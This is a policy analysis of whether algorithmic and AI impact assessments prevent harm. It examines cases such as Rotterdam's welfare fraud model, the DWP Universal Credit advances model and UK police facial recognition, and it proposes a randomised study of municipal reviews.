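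One of the studies in the review examined how officials in the EU and Britain used 31 regulatory assessments. They treated 16 of them, just over half, as a formality. They used 13 to understand the issue better and 13 to control the bureaucracy or handle conflict. Some assessments fell into more than one category.

The Scottish Government cautions that much of this research is old and that academics find it easier to criticise than to praise. None of the figures is about AI. Still, late starts and sparse documentation appear in several countries and kinds of assessment, so AI assessments are unlikely to avoid these problems just because the subject is new.

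A poor assessment can also do harm. Northern Ireland introduced a fair-treatment assessment for its policies, and researchers warned in 1999 that adopting it only in part could lead both Catholics and Protestants to see it as a token gesture. If a welfare office publishes a page of generic reassurance, claimants may see its next consultation the same way.

### Why reviews become a formality

The best-developed explanation is in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* by Selbst (2021), whose 2017 proposal for predictive policing appeared earlier. It starts from the fact that regulators need companies' cooperation, because only the people building a system know enough about it to foresee its effects. The law therefore has to ask them open-ended questions, which gives them a good deal of practical discretion over the answers.

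Companies then interpret the duty according to their own priorities. Suppose a law requires the vendor of the welfare model to "assess effects on vulnerable groups". The vendor's lawyers want a document that will protect the company in court, and its product managers want one that won't delay the release. They turn the duty into a template with a paragraph on each group, and the model doesn't change, even though everyone involved may be acting in good faith.

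Selbst distinguishes two purposes of an impact assessment. The first is to make developers think about harm while they can still change the design, which he expects to work only in organisations that feel a social obligation beyond complying with the law. The second is to record what developers decided and why, information the public and lawmakers otherwise lack. He thinks this record can justify the scheme whatever a company's motives, because it helps lawmakers write better rules later.

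The first half of this argument fits the evidence well. In New York, employers' discretion over whether the law applied to them may account for most of the missing audits. The second half looks too hopeful unless the law is strict about what goes into the record. A company that does as little review as possible will also write as little as possible, and a lawmaker would learn little from 10,000 assessments of a few sentences each. Selbst partly anticipates this problem, proposing that regulators study how companies develop software and ask for documentation at natural pauses in the work, when staff can most easily provide it. The documents also have to reach people who can use them, and a GBA Plus that stays inside the immigration department does not help Tao's clients.

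Selbst also acknowledges that reformers may get only one chance to pass a law, and that if they use it to require assessments, stronger rules may never follow. He accepts that lawmakers may need to go straight to stricter regulation for systems with unusual dangers, such as facial recognition.

His article is about companies, but public bodies face similar pressures. One possible cause, according to research reviewed by the Scottish Government, is that governments tell officials that assessments will bring major benefits, while expecting no significant change to existing practice and no extra cost. Ministers may also dislike anything that reduces their control. Some Dutch civil servants called gender assessments an "eye-opener", but more often the results caused resentment and resistance.

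### What seems to have improved reviews in Canada

Canada offers some evidence that reviews can become more than a formality. Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, who helped run the assessment scheme at the Treasury Board, told Kaye that the quality of assessments varied but had improved over the scheme's first five years. IT departments often handled the early assessments alone, and Deshaies thought that technical staff without a background in law or social effects might be poorly equipped to do them. Assessments got better when departments brought in lawyers and specialists in the relevant field. Hall gave the immigration department as an example. Deshaies said that departments that choose to consult his team tend to produce more robust work. The team holds monthly online meetings to answer departments' questions and comment on their assessments.

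Deshaies and Hall were describing their own scheme, and Kaye does not report any independent scoring of early and late assessments. The questionnaire also changed over those years, which may partly explain why the answers improved. But the explanation is plausible and matches the CSIRO survey, where unclear guidelines were a much more common complaint than resistance. The immigration department had also published around ten assessments by then, more than anyone else, so it had a chance to learn from practice that a department doing one assessment in five years does not have.

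Advice alone probably won't persuade an unwilling organisation to do a review. Ireland's experience with environmental assessments of plans and programmes suggests combining advice with enforcement. People challenged poor assessments in court while the Environmental Protection Agency championed the process, and together these efforts led more sectors to take part and made them more open to it.

An organisation can make its compliance easy to check by publishing one list of every automated system it uses. The list should include systems the organisation considers exempt, since outsiders could not identify these in Canada or New York. Each entry should give the system's launch date, the date of its assessment and a link to it. If there was no assessment, the entry should give the reason and the name of the person who decided. If the welfare office listed 12 systems, four with assessments and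 eight with reasons for not having one, a journalist could find the doubtful exemptions in an afternoon.

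## Whether reviews find harms before launch

Such a list would prove that the welfare office had carried out four reviews, but the office would still need to find out whether the reviews had prevented any wrong checks. Here, a review succeeds if three things happen. First, before the system affects anyone, reviewers record a specific harm and the group likely to suffer it. Second, the organisation changes or drops the system because of that finding. Third, after launch, fewer people suffer the harm than would have otherwise.

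The office's decision record from April meets the first two conditions. The reviewers recorded that version 2.0 wrongly selected 12.0% of honest migrants, and the office removed the number of past addresses from the model. The retest on old cases was encouraging, but only counts of live cases can meet the third condition. Amsterdam's correction also worked on old cases, but the bias reversed in the pilot.

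### Why success is hard to show

Prevented harms leave little trace. By removing past addresses, the office saves about 105 honest migrants a year from being wrongly checked, but none of them will ever know. If it had kept the variable, some of them would have complained, and a journalist might have found them. Public databases of AI incidents therefore record failures, and nobody can use them to work out how often reviews succeed.

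Organisations also seldom publish anything about systems they abandon. Canadian departments must publish an assessment before launch, so the requirement never applies to a system they drop at the design stage. If the assessment led a department to drop the system, the public record omits one of the scheme's successes.

Comparing organisations that do reviews with those that don't is also unreliable. A city that tests its model for bias may also have better data, more experienced caseworkers and a more cautious director. If its error rates are more equal across groups than a neighbouring city's, the review may have contributed nothing. The comparison can also make reviews look less effective than they are, because a city may review only the systems its staff already worry about. The comparison is impossible if a city doesn't count errors by group.

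### The Dutch FRAIA pilots

The Dutch government could have collected better evidence in 2023, when its interior ministry paid for pilots of the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a questionnaire that Utrecht University wrote for the ministry in 2021. FRAIA is separate from the FRIA that the EU requires, though it might satisfy part of that requirement. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilots, one of which was still unfinished at the time of writing.

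Eight of the projects belonged to municipalities, and the others to bodies such as the tax administration, the education inspectorate and the military police. Four concerned local welfare and care services, which the Dutch call the "social domain", and two concerned enforcement and public order. The systems ranged from simple rules to machine learning. Almost all of them had already been built or were in use, so most of the pilots came too late to find harms before development, and some came after launch.

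Each team was meant to spend five hours on the questionnaire, usually over two or three days, with an outside moderator. Three to twenty people attended each session. Participants liked hearing from colleagues with different expertise, and even the sceptics had a better opinion of the exercise afterwards.

Straatman and colleagues do not name any risk that a team found in a particular system, or any change that a team made. They do report that some groups found no threat to fundamental rights but raised ethical objections serious enough to take back to the people responsible. One participant said the process had "brought things to light" that needed action, including outside the project. Readers can't tell what those things were or whether anyone acted on them.

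The pilots were not set up to answer these questions, and nobody went back after a year to count harms. The organisers promised to make the feedback untraceable, and the Utrecht team did not normally have access to the completed forms. Its questionnaire asked participants whether the FRAIA had missed any pitfalls, but they could name only those they had noticed by other means.

The participants were also volunteers. Too few municipalities applied, so the organisers invited other public bodies. Straatman and colleagues think voluntary participation made very risky or controversial systems less likely to appear. In the sessions, teams often had time to discuss data quality and performance only in the abstract. The pilots are reasonable evidence that officials find these discussions useful. To learn whether the discussions prevent harm, the ministry could have asked each team for a one-page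 list of the harms it found and the changes it planned, then checked the list a year later.

### Systems changed or dropped before full use

A few cases come closer to success. The Dutch police use a program called the Crime Anticipation System to score locations by risk. During testing, one of its inputs was the percentage of residents with a non-Western migration background. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) report in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the police removed this input before the national launch in 2017. They don't say whether a formal review prompted the removal or whether the removal changed where officers went. The program still learned from past crime reports, which depend partly on where police had patrolled.

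The best-known company case became public through a leak, when Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built an experimental tool to rate job applicants and found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Engineers made the tool neutral to that word but could not rule out other forms of discrimination, and Amazon disbanded the team. Amazon's engineers had noticed the problem without a formal impact assessment. Recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations during development, so some applicants may have been affected.

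London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition, then paused it. The force resumed after a 2023 National Physical Laboratory test that it said gave it confidence in the software, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Computer Weekly reports that the test also found that false matches increased at match thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and that significantly more of them involved Black people. A force can avoid this problem by keeping its threshold higher, but the cameras had already scanned crowds before the laboratory found it.

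Fairness analyses may have helped keep Britain's welfare department from launching some fraud detection models, though the department hasn't said so. It piloted models to find fraud involving undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the department's own fairness analyses found disparities in a number of pilot tools. By July 2025 the department had put only one machine learning model into live use at scale, and it wasn't one of these pilots. The pilot models may also have been held back because they were inaccurate, expensive or unfinished.

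### Rotterdam and CNAF: no test for bias

Rotterdam used a welfare fraud model from 2018 to 2021. The consulting firm Accenture built it to score people already receiving welfare, using 315 variables and records of past fraud cases. According to Global Voices' *Undertones*, the variables included age, sex, marital status, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship and a social worker's opinion of how persuasive the person was.

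In 2023 journalists ran the model on anonymised data and found that it gave especially high risk scores to young migrant mothers who struggled financially and spoke limited Dutch. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

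Van Schie and colleagues argue that a reviewer could have identified the biases in Rotterdam's system before launch without seeing any code. They compared the list of indicators in a letter that Richard Moti, a city alderman, published in 2021 with the history of Dutch welfare policy. Enrolment in a language course can act as a proxy for migration. Questions about partners and household members reflect an old official suspicion of single mothers. In the 1970s, for example, publicly funded research on Surinamese and Antillean families linked single motherhood to dependence on welfare. They also argue that assessments such as the FRAIA include too little of this history, so officials may treat a loaded category as an ordinary fact about a claimant.

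Van Schie and colleagues' argument is persuasive for the most obvious variables. A reviewer who saw sex, parenthood and language skills on a list could have immediately asked for a test. Amsterdam's welfare recipients similarly objected to the use of year of birth before that city's pilot. But van Schie and colleagues already knew what the journalists had found. A list of variables also doesn't show whether taking a language course raises or lowers someone's score, or by how much. Amsterdam left out nationality and the obvious proxies, but its first model still wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities nearly twice as often. Reading the list is a good way to choose what to test, but the testing is still necessary.

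Companies have made the same mistake as Rotterdam. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. As FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes, federal regulators barred Rite Aid from using the technology in stores for five years, citing poor safeguards before launch and more false matches in shops serving mostly Black and Asian communities.

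### The British welfare model: disparities found after launch

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) kept using a fraud-detection model after testing it and finding disparities. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, usually wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. Since 2021–22 the department has used the model to flag requests that might be fraudulent. A member of staff then approves or refuses each one.

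A February 2024 internal analysis of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) AI fraud detection system found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The public saw the analysis only after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it through a freedom of information request. The department had also said in an annual report that its fairness results did "not present any immediate concerns", but had not published them, according to the charity's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. After criticism from a parliamentary committee, the department promised to publish its bias analysis, according to the charity's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

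DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group to staff, and how often staff agreed by refusing the payment. A figure of 2 means twice as often as in the comparison group.

The department did not publish the rates behind these ratios, so the last column uses invented rates for the comparison group. In this example, the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from that group, and 50 of those referrals are wrong.

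| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referral correct | Wrong referrals per 10,000 in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 66 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 44 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 77 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 199 |
| Not a UK national | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 117 |
| Claiming as a couple | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 73 |
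| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 | 27 |

The table shows the worst results for people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were much less likely to be correct. It made referrals 49 times as often for people over 65, but they account for only 0.1% of the data. The department acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups.

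It described referrals of UK and non-UK nationals as equally likely to lead to a refusal. That is accurate, but when the same share of referrals is correct in both groups, a group with more than twice as many referrals also has more than twice as many wrong ones.

The department's test is also flawed. It counts a result as good if a group's two figures are both above 1 or both below 1. Couples pass because the model refers them slightly less often and staff refuse far fewer of their referred requests. But in the example, couples face 73 wrong referrals per 10,000 requests, compared with 50 for single people. Couples would be worse off whenever more than about 21% of the referrals for single people are correct. The department would have seen this if it had counted the wrong referrals in each group.

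Age was the only protected characteristic in the published analysis. Fewer than 70% of the people the model referred had given usable answers to the optional equality questions, so the department did not use those answers. It therefore published no figures for sex, ethnicity or intersectional groups.

The department decided to keep using the model and retrain it. The department's defence is partly persuasive. Staff don't know that the model made a referral, and they receive some randomly chosen requests too. The model finds fraud about 2.9 times as well as random selection, and a wrong referral usually delays payment by one day. The benefit is also small. Over three years, staff refused about 7,000 requests that the model had referred, saving less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The model scores almost a million requests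 a year, so staff refuse roughly one in 430 because of it.

In August 2026 the IMA, an official body that protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA saw classified information and was satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. This rules out the most direct kind of discrimination but does not explain why the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. Proxies for nationality could be the cause.

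These analyses were all done after the launch, so none could have found a harm in advance. At least 17 months passed between the February 2024 findings and the promise to retrain. The retraining would count as a late success if the department's promised further analysis found fewer wrong referrals.

### Police facial recognition: a finding reversed and a harm outside the test

British police had even longer to act on the bias in their national photo search. The Home Office added facial recognition to the Police National Database in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021. According to Wilding and Boffey, its own tests in 2022 found more false matches for women than for men, and performance varied between racial groups. The Home Office did not commission an independent bias test until the winter of 2023. Police chiefs learned the results in September 2024 and raised the match threshold, but reversed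 the change a month later.

The laboratory's report became public in December 2025. The software found the right person in over 99% of searches if their photo was in the database, but if it was not, the software sometimes suggested somebody else. At one of the lower settings tested, the overall rate of such errors for Black people was 5.5%. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. A reviewer who compared only races, or only sexes, would have missed how high the error rate was for Black women.

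In this case the test worked and the police reversed the fix. There was also a failure before launch, because nobody commissioned the independent test until the software had been in use for about a decade. Several police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, criticised the police for putting the software into use without adequate safeguards (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*).

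The Home Office had the replacement algorithm tested before use and reported that it can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. This could become a clear success, but only if the police use those settings and someone measures the results.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the facial recognition algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) says that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that in a few cases officers relied on matches too heavily. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face comparison software, adds that officers did not always record their searches. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% produced at least one possible match. Forces had reported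 no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but without full records, nobody can count the people officers questioned because of a false match.

A test of facial recognition software cannot find disparities in whom police officers choose to scan. South Wales Police, which lost the *Bridges* case in 2020, also lets officers photograph someone with a phone and search for their face. The National Physical Laboratory tested the force's NeoFace software in 2023. In 2025, 24% of the 271 people whom officers chose to scan were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the local population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026). People from ethnic minorities made up 11% of those arrested in the area. Relative to arrests, officers therefore scanned them about 2.6 times as often as white people.

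This gap would remain even if the software treated every face equally, because officers decide whom to scan. Reviewers could have found it during a small trial by recording each person's ethnicity and the reason for the scan. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) recommends routine tests for bias from the software's design, its training data and the choice of people on a watchlist. Forces should also test for bias in officers' choices of whom to scan. The government plans an independent watchdog for police facial recognition, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The watchdog could require forces to record ethnicity and the reason for each scan from the first day of a trial.

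### A study that could settle the question

These cases show that reviewers can find unequal results if they test for them, but not how often reviews prevent harm. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared reviewed systems with similar unreviewed ones and measured the harm after launch. The welfare department has promised a before-and-after analysis, but it would cover only the retraining of one model. A government could run a better study with existing methods.

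Suppose 50 municipalities each expect to introduce about four systems in the next year that influence decisions about people. The government randomly picks half of them to start full fairness and inclusion reviews immediately, including error rates by group and a consultation. The other half do only what the law already requires, and start full reviews a year later. Because the choice is random, careful municipalities are likely to end up in both halves.

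Municipalities register each system when they first propose it, so the researchers can also follow the ones they abandon. If a municipality drops a model and goes back to caseworkers, the researchers measure the caseworkers' errors. Otherwise, a review that led a municipality to replace a mediocre model with something worse would look like a success.

An outside team reads the plans for every system and predicts its harms before launch. Each prediction must be specific enough to be proved wrong, for example, "Within six months, the model will wrongly select honest migrants at least five percentage points more often than other honest applicants". Municipalities in the first half receive the predictions and can act on them, while the predictions for the second half stay sealed.

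Keeping a warning secret raises an ethical problem, so an independent safety board should read the sealed predictions and immediately pass on any that involve serious or irreversible harm. This would make reviews look slightly less useful than they are, because some municipalities in the second half would benefit from the warnings too, but that bias is acceptable.

After three months and again after a year, a different team measures the results without knowing which half each municipality is in. It re-examines a random sample of cases, including people the system did not select, and contacts people who gave up before receiving a decision. It also looks for harms that nobody predicted.

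The number of systems matters more than the number of people each one affects. If 40% of systems in the second half cause a serious unequal harm and full reviews reduce this to 20%, detecting the difference would take about 80 systems in each half, using the earlier formula for error rates. Systems in the same municipality often share staff and vendors, so 100 would be safer. Twenty-five municipalities with four systems each would supply that many. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% would take about 350 systems in each half, before allowing for shared staff and vendors.

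The results would also distinguish success from two kinds of failure. If the predicted harms occur in the second half but rarely in the first, reviews work. If they occur equally often in both halves, municipalities are ignoring good warnings, as the police chiefs did. If reviewers failed to predict most of the harms that occur, they are looking for the wrong ones.

Researchers could run a cheaper study first. They could collect the plans and variable lists for 30 older systems, some with known harms and some that later tests found fair. They could then remove the names and ask reviewers to predict what happened. This would be a fairer test of van Schie and colleagues' argument about Rotterdam. However, reviewers might recognise the famous cases, and a language model helping them almost certainly would.

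Recruiting municipalities for the full study would be the hardest part, since the Dutch ministry struggled to fill 15 places. A government could pay for the reviews and make participation a condition of funding for new AI systems. In the EU, the study could still run after the FRIA duty starts in December 2027, because Article 27 requires neither error rates by group nor a consultation. Half of the municipalities could complete only the required form, and the other half could add error rates by group and a consultation.
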